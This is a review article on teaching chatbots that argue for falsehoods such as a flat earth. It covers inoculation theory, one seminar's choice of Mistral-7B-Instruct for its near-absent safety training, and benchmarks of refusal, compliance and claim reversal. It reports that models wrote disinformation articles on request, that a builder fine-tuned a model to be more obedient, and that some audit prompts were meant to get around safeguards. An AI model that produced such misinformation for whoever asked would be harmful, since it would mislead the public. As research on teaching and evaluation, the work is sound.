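# Using open language models with little safety training to generate misinformation for teaching

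## Chatbots that argue for falsehoods in order to teach

Some teachers and researchers build chatbots that argue for false claims, such as that the earth is flat or that vaccines do more harm than good. Learners know beforehand that the claims are false, and they practise arguing against the chatbot. The hope is that someone who has refuted a bad argument in a classroom will recognise it later when a relative or a stranger online makes it.

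In one lesson, a student might read a short introduction to the tricks people use to deny well-established science, then debate a chatbot that plays a flat-earther. The chatbot argues that if the earth were a ball, the oceans would run off the sides, since water always finds its level. The student has to work out what is wrong with this. *Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests for language models, includes the same argument along with its flaw, which is that gravity pulls everything towards the earth's centre of mass. "Down" points towards the centre wherever you stand, so the water stays put. If the student types that, the chatbot switches to claiming that photographs from space prove nothing, because the agencies that publish them are in on it. Physics won't help much here, so the student has to name the tactic, a conspiracy theory that turns any evidence against the claim into evidence of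 a cover-up. The chatbot then concedes and the conversation ends. *Chatbots to strengthen democracy* (2024), by Siegert, Nehring and colleagues, describes a 2024 seminar in which students in Magdeburg and Berlin built a flat-earth chatbot.

### What produces the flat-earther's lines

The flat-earther is a denier character, a role in which a chatbot argues against established facts. Its lines are written by a language model, a program that takes text and computes the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. To write a reply, the program repeatedly picks a word or fragment according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, recomputing the probabilities each time. They depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training. Even a small model has billions of parameters.

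Developers usually set these numbers in stages, starting with prediction. The model processes an enormous amount of text, and after each batch the developers' software slightly adjusts the parameters so that the fragment that actually came next gets a higher probability. If *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct fragment, training lowers the average of −log *p* over all the text. This formula doesn't measure truth, so on a flat-earth forum, where the most likely next sentence is false, a model scores well by predicting that sentence.

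A model at this stage continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers then use instruction tuning, training the model further on requests paired with good answers until it mostly does what people ask. Next comes safety training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests or soften its answers to them. The developers show it such requests together with the answers they would like, or reward those answers when the model produces them. In practice, they often mix this stage with instruction tuning. A refusal is an explicit "no" to what the user asked. *Efficacy of Educational Misinformation Games* (Shi, 2023) records an early example in which ChatGPT, asked to pretend to convince someone that vaccines don't work, apologised and replied that this went against accepted scientific evidence.

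The chatbot's builder creates a flat-earther with a system prompt rather than in any of these stages. A system prompt is fixed text placed before the conversation, and the user normally never sees it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) prints one from an experiment on whether immigrants without legal status should pay the lower in-state rate at state colleges. That prompt gives the model a role (an AI assistant) and an aim (win the user over), sets an eighth-grade reading level and caps each reply at 60 words. A prompt for a denier character needs similar parts. The system prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so deleting it removes the character. Where the character conflicts with the model's safety training, either can prevail.

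### Open weights and willingness

Some developers keep a model's parameters on their own servers and give the public access through a website or a paid connection. Others publish the parameters, and anyone can download such an open-weight model and run it on their own machine. A school that does this keeps its pupils' conversations on site and has the same model from one term to the next. It also needs somebody who can set the model up, and Driscoll and Kumar (2025), in *DoYouTrustAI*, point out that most users lack the skill.

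The other property is whether the model refuses. A weakly safety-trained model, meaning one with little or no safety training, seldom does. Some open-weight models are weakly safety-trained, but many others have strong safeguards. Models that run only on their makers' servers don't always refuse either. *Just Asking Questions* (2025), an audit of how commercial chatbots respond to questions about conspiracy theories, found that the chatbots generally called the theory a conspiracy theory and countered it with facts. Google's often avoided political topics. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that people could use without downloading a model, responded very differently from the rest, especially in a setting called "Fun Mode".

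Driscoll and Kumar's own tool produces misleading text with ChatGPT, a closed, safety-trained model. A pupil names a historical figure, and ChatGPT writes a short biography that is accurate half the time and subtly misleading the other half. One says Benjamin Franklin "struggled with the concept of electricity" before flying his kite. The pupil judges whether the text is true, and if it was misleading, the tool immediately highlights the altered details and prints a correction. ChatGPT doesn't refuse, probably because a mildly unflattering falsehood about Franklin, with the correction attached, is very different from what safety training aims to stop. So a lesson in spotting falsehoods doesn't necessarily require a weakly safety-trained model. Nor does an ordinary classroom debate of the sort described in the University of Melbourne's *GenAI as debate partner*, since neither side has to be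 false. If such a model is needed at all, it is when the falsehood is one the developers meant to prevent and the character must defend it turn after turn.

A chatbot built to play a flat-earther can also fail without refusing. In *The LLM Chatbot as a conversation buddy for Scientific Inquiry*, Yang, Ang and colleagues (2025) at the National University of Singapore told students to convince an ordinary chatbot that the sun goes around the earth, using their own observations of the sky. Many reported that it could not be done. The chatbots kept the conversation going but returned every time to the accepted view, and the few students who succeeded had first set the conversation among medieval or ancient people with little information. The chatbots were sticking to what most of their training text contains rather than declining a request, so a flat-earth chatbot built on a model that never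 refuses may still keep returning to accepted astronomy.

### Misinformation and inoculation

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the person spreading it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads to deceive. The flat-earth character produces misinformation, but it isn't disinformation as long as the student knows what the exercise is. The same text becomes disinformation if someone posts it in a forum to fool strangers.

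Most of these projects rely on inoculation, which the psychologist William McGuire pioneered in the 1960s. As with a vaccine, people see a weakened version of a misleading argument together with its refutation, and this should help them resist the full version later. McGuire worked with beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the value of brushing your teeth. Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019), in *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation*, describe how later researchers applied the method to contested subjects like climate change, and to people who had already seen the misinformation. Inoculation is also called prebunking, as opposed to debunking, which corrects a falsehood after people have come to believe it.

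An inoculation can target the facts or the reasoning in misinformation. In *Cranky Uncle*, Cook (2021) prefers to target the reasoning, because people who learn to spot a trick in one subject will find it used in others. Cook cites an experiment in which people who had learned about a tobacco-industry technique no longer fell for the same technique in climate misinformation. The usual checklist of tricks is FLICC: fake experts, logical fallacies, impossible expectations, cherry picking and conspiracy theories.

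Inoculation can also be passive, where people read the refutation, or active, where they have to produce arguments themselves. McGuire suspected the active kind would work better because it takes more thought.

### From scripted games to improvised argument

Active inoculation reached a mass audience through games. Roozenbeek and van der Linden built *Bad News* with the Dutch media platform DROG and put it online in February 2018. The player acts as a producer of fake news for about fifteen minutes. The game shows a short text or an image and offers a few written responses. Players gain followers and credibility by choosing what a real propagandist would choose. They lose credibility if they lie too blatantly or behave like a decent journalist, and they lose the game if their credibility drops to zero. They can earn six badges, for impersonation, emotional content, polarisation, conspiracy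 theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. Shi describes two similar games: *Harmony Square*, which covers political manipulation in ten minutes, and *Fake It To Make It*, where the player runs fake news sites for money.

Cook's *Cranky Uncle* followed on 15 December 2020 (George Mason University, *Mason climate communication researchers smartphone game helps combat misinformation*, 2020). A bad-tempered cartoon uncle teaches the player the techniques of science denial through sequences of screens followed by quiz questions. In one type of question, the player sees a false statement and identifies which of four techniques it uses. Players who do well advance through the uncle's moods, such as "peevish".

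In November 2018 the New York Times ran a chatbot by Karin Tamerius, a psychiatrist, for rehearsing a Thanksgiving argument with a relative from the other political camp. *Conversation with your angry uncle over Thanksgiving* (Bownds, 2018) passes on its advice to ask open questions, reflect the answers back and agree before disagreeing. In January 2024 Tamerius announced a version that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, according to EIN Presswire's *Dr. Karin Tamerius Unveils AI ‘Angry Uncle Bot’ to Cool Tempers* (2024). The chatbot need not say anything false, and it teaches tact more than refutation. But the Magdeburg and Berlin students made the same move from prepared material to a language model that spring with their science deniers.

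Using a language model mainly makes the learner do more. With four options on the screen, a student only has to recognise the right answer, whereas in a conversation the student has to find the flaw unaided and put it into words, and the character then responds to those words. No two sessions are alike. A builder can also change the topic easily by rewriting the system prompt, which is useful if, as *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026) reports, misinformation games often have to mirror current tactics to stay effective. The same paper argues for putting live AI agents into such games so that players can practise against automated misinformation in real time.

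The flat-earth lesson also changes the learner's role from playing the liar, as in *Bad News* and *Cranky Uncle*, to arguing against a chatbot's false claims. Both exercises count as active in McGuire's sense, but good results for one don't necessarily carry over to the other.

An improvising chatbot gives teachers less control than a scripted game. The writer of a scripted game can put the right correction next to each falsehood, but no one reads a chatbot's replies before the student does. A reply may contain an argument the student cannot answer, or a new falsehood that no one planned to correct. The character may also give in after one weak objection, which teaches very little. This is a basic problem because inoculation theory calls for a *weakened* dose of misinformation, and no one checks the strength of improvised arguments beforehand. In Driscoll and Kumar's tool, which falls between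 the two approaches, the model makes up the falsehood but has to supply the correction with it.

### Where these chatbots fit in educational research

In *GenAI and misinformation in education*, Fulsher, Pagkratidou and Kendeou (2025) surveyed the peer-reviewed experiments and classroom studies on the subject. They searched six databases in November 2024, found 249 records, and kept 20 studies, which they sorted by what the AI did.

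Six studies used models to identify misconceptions, for instance by finding the mistaken idea behind a pupil's wrong answer. The models were poor at this in mathematics and better in English and science. Seven studies concerned what the reviewers call "(re)producing" misinformation, mostly unintended errors. For example, college students who wrote essays with ChatGPT handed in false claims and made-up sources. The remaining seven studies were about prebunking, which the reviewers found most promising.

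A chatbot that argues for a flat earth belongs with prebunking, because that is its purpose. The most similar of the 20 studies is probably *A Mystery for You*, a fake news game in which a GPT model generates the content. Judged by its output alone, though, the chatbot would belong with the studies of misinformation production. Prebunking projects can also easily produce misinformation by accident. Another of them used ChatGPT to write stories about students with depression, and the mental health professionals who tried it out found several misconceptions about depression in the stories.

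The reviewers' advice to schools has the same problem. They rate prebunking with AI as low in risk and high in benefit, provided that the class discusses the model's limits. They also advise against using AI-generated learning materials that no one has reviewed. A chatbot that improvises as a denier fits both descriptions. The 20 studies don't show which description matters more, because most of them examined what the models wrote rather than what students learned.

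### The dilemma

Developers usually try to train models not to argue for falsehoods. A model that will argue fluently for a conspiracy theory, without ever stepping out of the role, is as useful to a propagandist as to a teacher, and their requests can look identical. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers told several leading models to argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about, and belief in the theories rose. One model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused. Most people would call that the better result, but a teacher who wanted a convincing flat-earther would have to use another model. Siegert and colleagues chose Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI, because it had "almost no safety training".

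## How a science-denier chatbot is built, and why one team chose Mistral 7B

The seminar began in April 2024 as a master's course that ran in parallel at the participating universities, with instructors from Magdeburg, the Technical University of Berlin and the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). Groups of four or five students had one term to build a chatbot that argues for a conspiracy theory on a topic of their choice. Topics included evolution, climate change, vaccines, green energy, intelligent design, the flat earth, the incel community (men online who blame women for their lack of a partner) and the joke theory that birds aren't real. The organisers ran the seminar as a contest, so they gave every group the same software and the same language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and banned images.

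Siegert and colleagues state two conflicting aims. They first say they want chatbots with which people can practise talking to a friend or relative who is drifting into far-right or conspiracy beliefs. A page later they write that the seminar "does not aim to develop chatbots to practice debunking", and that it teaches students new AI technology and tests whether the idea is feasible. The first is probably the aim of the long-term project and the second the aim of the course. The difference matters for judging the result, because the course can succeed even if the chatbots don't make anyone better at handling denial, which is the test for a training tool.

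### One turn of the conversation

The platform consists of a web page where the user types, a backend program in which each group writes its rules, and the language model. The model receives a text to continue, but not the rules, and the backend steers the character by changing that text from turn to turn. Siegert and colleagues call this dynamic prompting.

Suppose the flat-earther claims that the oceans would run off a ball, and the student types that gravity pulls water towards the earth's centre. The web page sends the student's message to the backend, where RASA, a toolkit for building chatbots, classifies it. The classifier learns from example sentences that the developers have labelled, and it assigns each new message one intent from a fixed list. An intent is what the user is trying to do, such as greeting the character, asking for a hint or contradicting a claim. RASA should classify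 the message about gravity as a contradiction.

The backend then looks up its rule for contradictions, which gives the chatbot one behaviour by default and another when the user contradicts it. Each behaviour is a prompt template that describes the character's personality and style of answering. For example, the backend might replace the template for a flat-earther who lectures with one for a flat-earther who gets defensive and changes the subject.

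Below the template, the backend pastes the conversation so far as a theatre script. This format suits a language model because, after a page of dialogue between a student and a stubborn flat-earther, the most likely continuation is another stubborn line. The script is also the character's only memory, because the model keeps nothing between turns. It gets longer with every exchange, but the model can only process a limited amount of text. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023), the company's technical paper, gives a limit of 8,192 word fragments, which leaves room for several dozen short exchanges.

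Mistral-7B-Instruct writes the flat-earther's next line and the web page displays it. If the student has met the goal under the backend's rules, for instance by naming the trick, the backend also signals the page, which can then show a success message.

The chatbot depends heavily on its classifier, which is fairly crude. It can detect that a student disagrees, but not whether the student's reason is any good. "Gravity pulls water towards the centre" and "no it doesn't, you fool" both count as contradictions. Some groups got around this by using the language model a second time. They gave it the conversation and a few worked examples, asked it a question such as whether the user had contradicted himself, and fed the answer into their rules. The same small model therefore both argued with the student and judged the conversation. Siegert and colleagues don't report checking how often its judgements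 were right.

### Five techniques and a belief level

The students took their characters' tactics from FLICC, the checklist of denial techniques. The flat-earth examples in this table are made up.

| Technique | How it works | Flat-earth example |
|---|---|---|
| Fake experts | Presents someone without relevant expertise as an authority | A retired plumber "proves" on video that the horizon is level |
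| Logical fallacies | Draws a conclusion that doesn't follow | Bathwater lies flat, so the sea must too |
| Impossible expectations | Demands proof that nobody could supply | No photograph counts unless the doubter took it from orbit |
| Cherry picking | Uses the few observations that suit the claim | One photo of a skyline across a lake, and no mention of ships that vanish hull first |
| Conspiracy theories | Puts contrary evidence down to secret plotters | Space agencies fake the pictures |

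The categories overlap. If the plumber says that a space agency once sacked him for telling the truth, he fits both the fake expert and conspiracy theory categories. A human teacher would accept either answer, but a program needs a rule for such cases.

The group that built the evolution denier first collected the most common arguments against evolution and sorted them by FLICC technique. They told users to explain why evolution is real and point out the errors in the chatbot's logic, and the chatbot rewarded users who spotted the fallacies and stayed civil. Sorting the arguments beforehand probably makes the marking easier, because if the template instructs the character to cherry-pick, the backend already has the correct label stored. Siegert and colleagues don't explain how the group dealt with fallacies that the model makes up on the spot, which have no label.

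To measure civility, students used sentiment analysis, which estimates the emotional tone of a text. One group, apparently the flat-earth one, used TextBlob, a free software library that scores text from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), mainly by looking up its words in a list. This is quick, but it can't distinguish rudeness to a person from criticism of an argument, so a student who calmly writes "that is a terrible argument, and here is why" may score as hostile.

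The climate group gave its character a belief level, a number for how firmly the character holds its view, so that a good conversation could ideally change its mind. The language model has no such number inside it, but in a design like this, the backend can store the level and use it to choose the template.

The numbers in this flat-earth example are invented, because Siegert and colleagues give none. The level starts at 80 out of 100. An insult adds 10, a correct fact subtracts 15, naming the technique subtracts 30, and a polite tone subtracts another 5. The backend uses a template for a confident flat-earther when the level is above 60, a wavering one from 30 to 60, and a conceding one below 30.

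| What the student does | Change | New level | Template for the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the flat-earther an idiot | +10 | 90 | Confident |
| Politely explains that gravity pulls water towards the earth's centre | −20 | 70 | Confident |
| Politely says that blaming faked photographs is a conspiracy theory | −35 | 35 | Wavering |
| Politely explains that the earth's curve is too slight to notice from an airliner | −20 | 15 | Conceding |

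After the insult, the character scoffs and repeats that water finds its level. After the explanation about gravity, it stops arguing about the oceans and turns to the photographs, which it says the space agencies fake. When the student names that tactic, the character admits that it can't think of any evidence it would accept, but adds that the horizon looks flat from a plane. The last explanation brings the level below 30, and the character gives in and the success message appears.

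The weights determine what the exercise teaches. With these weights, a polite student who only recites facts wins in three moves (80, 60, 40, 20), and one who only names techniques wins in two (80, 45, 10). If a correct fact took off 25, facts alone would also win in two moves, and nobody would need to learn FLICC. Students could also cheat if the classifier reacts to the words "conspiracy theory", because they could type them every time and win without understanding anything.

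### Testing the claim about safety training

The chatbot works only if the model is willing to write the flat-earther's lines. Siegert and colleagues argue that safety training prevents models such as ChatGPT from generating fake news, while Mistral-7B-Instruct has almost no such training and can generate it. Their source is an interview with Arthur Mensch, Mistral AI's chief executive, on the technology podcast No Priors. The episode's listing, No Priors' *Mistral 7B and the Open Source Revolution With Arthur Mensch* (2023), shows a segment of about six and a half minutes on guardrails and safety. Mensch is a good source on how the company trained its model, but a test would better show a chatbot builder how the model behaves. The seminar couldn't provide one because every group had to use the same model.

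Mistral AI's statements agree with the citation. In its release post, *Mistral 7B* (27 September 2023), the company writes that it made the instruct version by fine-tuning the base model on publicly available instruction datasets, and that the result "does not have any moderation mechanism". Jiang and colleagues call this version a "simple and preliminary demonstration", though they offer an optional guardrail prompt.

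Mistral AI seems to have added the sentence about moderation only after outsiders pointed out that the model had none. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* reports, from an archived copy of the page, that the company added it after the safety researcher Paul Röttger publicised some of the model's answers, which went well beyond misinformation. According to *XSTest* (2023), a set of test questions for finding models that refuse too much or too little, its researchers sent Mistral AI examples of unsafe answers, and the sentence appeared shortly afterwards.

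A model without a moderation mechanism can still refuse requests. *XSTest* tested the first version of Mistral-7B-Instruct on 200 requests that were meant to be refused. The model fully refused 23.5% of them, partly refused 12.5% and complied with the remaining 64%. GPT-4 fully refused 97.5%, as did the large version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, when run without a system prompt. Mistral AI hasn't published its training data, so we can only guess why its model refuses some requests. The public instruction sets may have contained some refusals, which the model learned from.

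In the most relevant test, reported in *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2023) asked ten models for news articles supporting 20 false stories, such as that vaccines cause autism or that planes spray chemtrails. They requested six articles per story from each model, three from a headline alone and three from a headline with a summary, for a total of 120 per model. Mistral refused none of the requests and attached a disclaimer to three articles, while Llama 2 refused 42 and attached 24 disclaimers.

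These counts come from GPT-4 because the human raters covered only seven models, and Mistral wasn't one of them. GPT-4 tended to overcount disclaimers, finding 52 for the model Falcon where people had counted 11. Mistral's true count may therefore be even lower than three, and the description "almost no safety training" looks about right for refusals.

However, GPT-4 also rated how far each article supported the false story, and it found that Mistral, like ChatGPT, sometimes wrote articles that disagreed with the story the researchers had told it to support. If Siegert and colleagues had simply wanted the most compliant model in the study, Vicuna, another open-weight model, would have been a better choice. It gave no refusals or disclaimers, according to the human raters, and it rarely disagreed with the false stories. But it has 33 billion parameters to Mistral's 7 billion and needs a much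 bigger machine. Vykopal and colleagues also didn't test conversation, where a character has to keep up the falsehood while somebody argues back.

The same study undercuts the seminar's other reason, that ChatGPT can't produce fake news. By the human raters' count, ChatGPT refused 3 of 120 requests, added a disclaimer to 12 articles and wrote the other 105 without any warning. In a later study from the same institute, open models did not always refuse less often than closed ones. Zugecova, Macko and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation*, asked six models for 2,268 false articles, most of them aimed at particular audiences such as parents or rural residents. Mistral-Nemo, a newer open-weight model from Mistral AI, and OpenAI's closed GPT-4o each refused at most 1% of the time, while Google's open-weight Gemma 2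 refused about 65% of the time.

The seminar paper doesn't specify which version of Mistral-7B-Instruct the groups used. *XSTest* tested version 0.1, and Vykopal and colleagues added Mistral to their study in September 2023, before version 0.2 existed. The version may not have mattered much, since The Decoder's *Mistral 7B gets new version with Function Calling* reports that version 0.3 had no moderation mechanisms either. Mistral AI's undated documentation page *Model weights* describes the company's open models in general, including some from mid-2025, as "not tuned for safety", so that users can work out moderation for their own purposes.

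All of these tests are dated, and a 2023 result for a small model is a poor guide to what Mistral AI offers today. The closest thing to a current test is an audit of Le Chat, the company's consumer chatbot, by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news. *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* (Blachez, 2026) describes how NewsGuard tested the free version in April 2026 on ten false claims about the Iran war, using three types of prompt for each. In English, Le Chat repeated one of the ten claims in response to neutral questions, six in response to prompts that treated the claim as true, and eight in response to requests for something to spread, such as a breaking news story. In total, it repeated the falsehood in 15 of 30 responses in English and 17 of 30 in French.

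Only the last kind of prompt resembles what a denier character has to do, and eight out of ten suggests that Mistral AI's products still comply readily. But ten prompts are very few, and some included instructions meant to get around safeguards. Le Chat also searches the web, and some of its errors came from propaganda sites it cited, not from a lack of safety training. Mistral-7B-Instruct, running on its own in a seminar, can't search the web.

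### Another builder, another model

*LLM Echo Chamber* (Ma, 2024), a project at Imperial College London, also used a model chosen for its weak safeguards. Ma built a simulated chatroom in which several chatbots with names like "Mr.Dinosaur" argue against vaccines and agree with one another. Unlike the seminar, the project was for studying how misinformation spreads, not for teaching. GPT-4 rated how persuasive and harmful the messages were.

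Ma chose Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, because the model had to answer as fast as people do in a real chatroom, run on modest local hardware and have limited safeguards. Unlike Siegert and colleagues, Ma tested the safeguards before choosing. Out of 520 harmful instructions, Phi-2 complied with 482 (93%), the 7-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma with 454, GPT-3.5 with 9 and the small version of Llama 2 with 8. Ma still trained Phi-2 further to make it more obedient.

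Gemma accepted 87% of harmful instructions in Ma's test, and Gemma 2 refused about 65% of the requests from Zugecova and colleagues. The two tests used different requests and models of different sizes, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the gap is big enough to show that a model's brand is a poor guide to whether it will comply, so a builder has to test the exact version. Ma's test took one list of instructions and a count of the answers, so a seminar could do the same with its own topics in an afternoon.

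### Practical reasons for open weights

A team might also want an open-weight model for reasons unrelated to refusals. Those reasons apply equally to a model with strong safeguards, such as Llama 2, so they don't by themselves justify choosing one with weak safety training.

Privacy is probably the best of these reasons. A student who argues with a vaccine sceptic or an incel may reveal political opinions, a medical history or trouble at home. Running the model on site keeps this information from outside companies only if the rest of the system runs there too. Ma's chatroom used a local model for the chatbots' lines but sent the conversation so far to OpenAI for GPT-3.5 to summarise. Siegert and colleagues don't state where their model ran.

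Cost is a weaker reason to choose Mistral 7B than it looks, because paid services are cheap too. Mistral 7B needs a graphics card with about 16 gigabytes of memory, or less if the builder compresses the parameters. There is no fee per message, so a university that already owns the card pays almost nothing. But Vykopal and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT could have written all 1,200 of their articles for roughly ten dollars.

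A downloaded model also has the advantage of staying the same. In a trial run in March 2023, Vykopal and colleagues found that ChatGPT refused or added a disclaimer in 25 of 120 cases. In the main experiment later that year, it did so in 15. They attribute the difference to OpenAI having changed the model in between. A chatbot that played a flat-earther in spring could therefore start defending science in autumn, or the reverse. Providers also withdraw old models. Mistral AI's reference page, *Mistral 7B*, gives 30 March 2025 as the model's retirement date and names a replacement, but still offers the parameters for download. Anyone who has them can rerun the 2024 seminar against the same opponent, though it will be as limited as it was in 2023.

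Every group in the seminar needed to use the same model, so that differences between the chatbots would come from the students' work. This is the only practical reason Siegert and colleagues give. A closed model would also have met this need, provided that its owner didn't update it during the term.

### Results the seminar didn't report

Each group tested its chatbot on users at the second and third milestones with the UEQ+, a questionnaire about what a product is like to use. Siegert and colleagues publish no results from these studies, and they do not report any test of whether users recognised denial better after talking to a chatbot. The paper's section on learning outcomes lists skills that the student developers are supposed to have gained, such as project management and argument analysis, but gives no measurements of them.

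Siegert and colleagues also assert that the chatbots can "convincingly impersonate their roles", but their only evidence is two screenshots, one of the flat-earther and one of the intelligent-design chatbot. They planned to catalogue the chatbots' errors later, and they list as an open question whether such chatbots can train anyone in the relevant conversational skills. They also mention that developing prompts by trial and error soon took more time than the students had.

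The paper mentions a "protected environment" for trying out the chatbots, but it doesn't report what the test users agreed to, whether anyone corrected the false claims with them afterwards, or whether an ethics board saw the plans. The universities may have taken care of all this and left it out of a short workshop paper. By contrast, Zugecova and colleagues report that their institution's ethics board approved the decision to withhold the code that generated their false articles.

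## How safety training changes a character that must argue for a falsehood

A denier character has to keep defending its claim until the student finds the flaw. A safety-trained model can fail at this in four ways. Suppose a student points out that ships disappear over the horizon hull first, and a flat-earther character has to answer.

| What the model does | The flat-earther's reply |
|---|---|
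| Refuses | "I can't argue that the earth is flat, because that would be misinformation." |
| Labels the trick | "Here's some cherry picking: my zoom lens once brought a hull back into view, so ships never go over a horizon." |
| Softens the claim | "Some people feel that the sea looks flat, though there may be other explanations." |
| Silently argues the opposite | "Ships vanish hull first because the sea curves away from you." |

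The reply about the zoom lens is an example of labelled compliance, which means doing what the user asked while naming the trick or falsehood in the same answer.

A refusal is easy to spot, so the chatbot's program can discard it and ask the model again. A silent reversal is harder to catch because it reads like any other reply. For example, a character meant to argue that the earth is flat might agree with the student that the sea is curved.

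Safety training can cause all four failures, but it isn't always the cause. The chatbots in the Singapore exercise never refused anything, but they kept returning to accepted astronomy.

### Refusals and labels

*DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) measured how often four leading models refuse and how often they label when asked to deflect a claim, that is, to respond without addressing its substance. Most requests named one of three fallacies to use: whataboutism (pointing to someone else's wrongdoing), ad hominem (attacking the person who made the claim) or red herring (changing the subject). Kanke combined 80 claims with 15 wordings of the request and ran each combination five times on each model, which produced 24,000 answers, 23,990 of them usable. Two other language models judged the answers without being shown which model had written them or how the request was worded.

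This table gives the percentage of requests that each model refused, for five of the seven kinds of request.

| Request | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, with the fallacy named | 37.6 | 32.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| From someone running a political campaign | 85.2 | 100.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| From someone who wants to manipulate an opponent | 66.2 | 99.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
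| For a debate coach preparing examples for students | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Plain, with no fallacy named | 67.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

GPT-5.5 refused nearly all requests about the same 80 claims or none of them, depending on who seemed to be asking and why. A teacher who states the purpose is therefore unlikely to be refused. But between 89.2% and 99.1% of the answers to the debate-coach request, depending on the model, named the fallacy right before or after using it.

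On a worksheet, a teacher wants a bad argument to come with the name of its technique. The student can read the two together, or the teacher can cover the name and use it as the answer key. For inoculation, the name is at least the start of the refutation. In a dialogue, though, the student is supposed to identify the technique. Doing so was the student's strongest move in the belief-level example, and a character that announces its own cherry picking takes that move away from the student.

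The labels probably have more to do with the wording of the request than with safety training. The debate-coach request asks for an example of a named fallacy, so it is natural to answer "here is a red herring" and then give one. DeepSeek and Grok labelled their answers too, although they refused almost nothing. When the request didn't name a fallacy, labels became rare. The share of Grok's answers with neither a label nor a disclaimer rose from 64.4% to 98.7%. GPT-5.5's rose from 9.1% to 48.9%, and nearly all the rest were refusals of requests that mentioned a political campaign. For the neutral requests alone, its share must have been at least 88%.

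Claude, by contrast, refused more often when the request named no fallacy (69.8%) than when it named one (43.8%). It almost never produced a deflection without a label or a disclaimer, however the request was worded.

A system prompt telling the flat-earther to "use cherry picking" may therefore lead the model to label its own fallacy, which spoils the lesson. The program could hide that label from the student and store it, so that even the fallacies the model improvises would be labeled. Kanke didn't test this, and a model can mislabel its own argument.

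Only 20 of the benchmark's 80 claims are false, and deflecting "The Earth is flat" means steering away from the flat earth, whereas a flat-earth lesson needs a character who defends it. The 20 true claims are a better match, because a character who denies the moon landings has to dodge "Apollo 11 landed humans on the Moon". Claude refused most often on these (54.3%, against 38.7% for contested opinions), and in eight answers it said it was declining because the claim was true. Averaged over all the models and wordings, though, the claim made little difference, with refusal rates ranging from 19.3% for the least refused claim to 30.3% for the most refused.

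The type of fallacy mattered more. Claude and GPT-5.5 refused most plain requests for an ad hominem but accepted most plain requests for the other two fallacies. It may therefore be easier to get a flat-earther who changes the subject than one who insults a scientist. However, only the ad hominem requests named an opponent to attack, which may explain part of the difference in refusals.

None of the claims is about vaccines, and every answer is a single reply with no conversation before it. No human checked the judges' decisions, though the two judges agreed on whether the model had refused in 98.9% of answers.

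### Softened and reversed claims

Softening and reversal are harder to count, because someone has to compare what the model wrote with what it was supposed to write. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this for summaries in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. Their dataset, FaithConflict, contains 940 pairs of short documents that read like reports from a large research institution. The documents in a pair differ only in the central claim, which agrees with what language models take to be true in one and contradicts it in the other. The model has to summarise the document, and passes if it reports the claim as written, even if it adds a separate disclaimer.

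The main measure is a simple subtraction:

gap = (% of faithful summaries when the model agrees with the claim) − (% when it disagrees)

A model that reports whatever the document states has a gap of zero. Zahraei and colleagues tested 22 checkpoints (saved copies of models), some from successive stages of the same model's training. When given a simple request for a summary, every model had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points.

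The most striking case is Tulu 3 70B, an open-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI. After instruction tuning, it summarised 90.9% of the disagreeable documents on safety topics (such as health misinformation) faithfully and silently reversed the claim in 6.2%. The developers then applied preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the better answer more probable and the other less so. Afterwards, only 36.3% of the summaries were faithful and 46.9% reversed the claim, while softening rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. A flat-earth chatbot that behaved this way would defend the round earth in almost half of its lines, and the program could not catch those lines by checking for refusals.

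Other models failed in more visible ways on the same topics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to summarise 46.6% of the documents and reversed only 1.3%. Google's Gemma 3 27B often reported the claim correctly but added a disclaimer.

Zahraei and colleagues also tested whether safety training is the cause, which most of this literature does not do. They put a small base model, Llama 3.1 8B, through Tulu's training twice, once with the safety examples and once without. Leaving them out made the final model 7.5 points more faithful on safety topics, so the safety examples explain some of the loss there. But over all topics the gap only shrank from 21.8 to 20.2 points. Most of it had another cause, possibly that the preference pairs reward answers that agree with accepted knowledge. When the researchers rebuilt the pairs so that the faithful summary was the preferred one, and repeated only the preference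 training, the gap halved.

This weakens the case for choosing a model because it has had little safety training, since such a model may still correct the flat-earther's claims. Mistral-7B-Instruct sometimes contradicted the false stories in the test by Vykopal and colleagues. It may still have an advantage, because Mistral AI's description of its first instruct model matches how the models with the smallest gaps, 6 points or less, were trained. Those models had gone through instruction tuning without explicit safety examples and hadn't reached preference training.

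All this is only indirect evidence about role-play, because someone who asks for a summary wants to know what a document states, while someone who sets up a flat-earther has openly asked for a performance. Zahraei and colleagues leave dialogue as an open question, but they found that the style of the text matters. With 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, reversals nearly disappeared (2 in 4,592 responses), and the models mostly softened the claims instead. A flat-earther chatting with a student sounds more like a post than an institutional report, so softening may be the more likely problem. Explicitly telling models to report the source faithfully raised the typical model's score by 8.8 points but made five of the fifteen models they tested it on do worse. A line in the system prompt telling the character never to back down could be just as unreliable.

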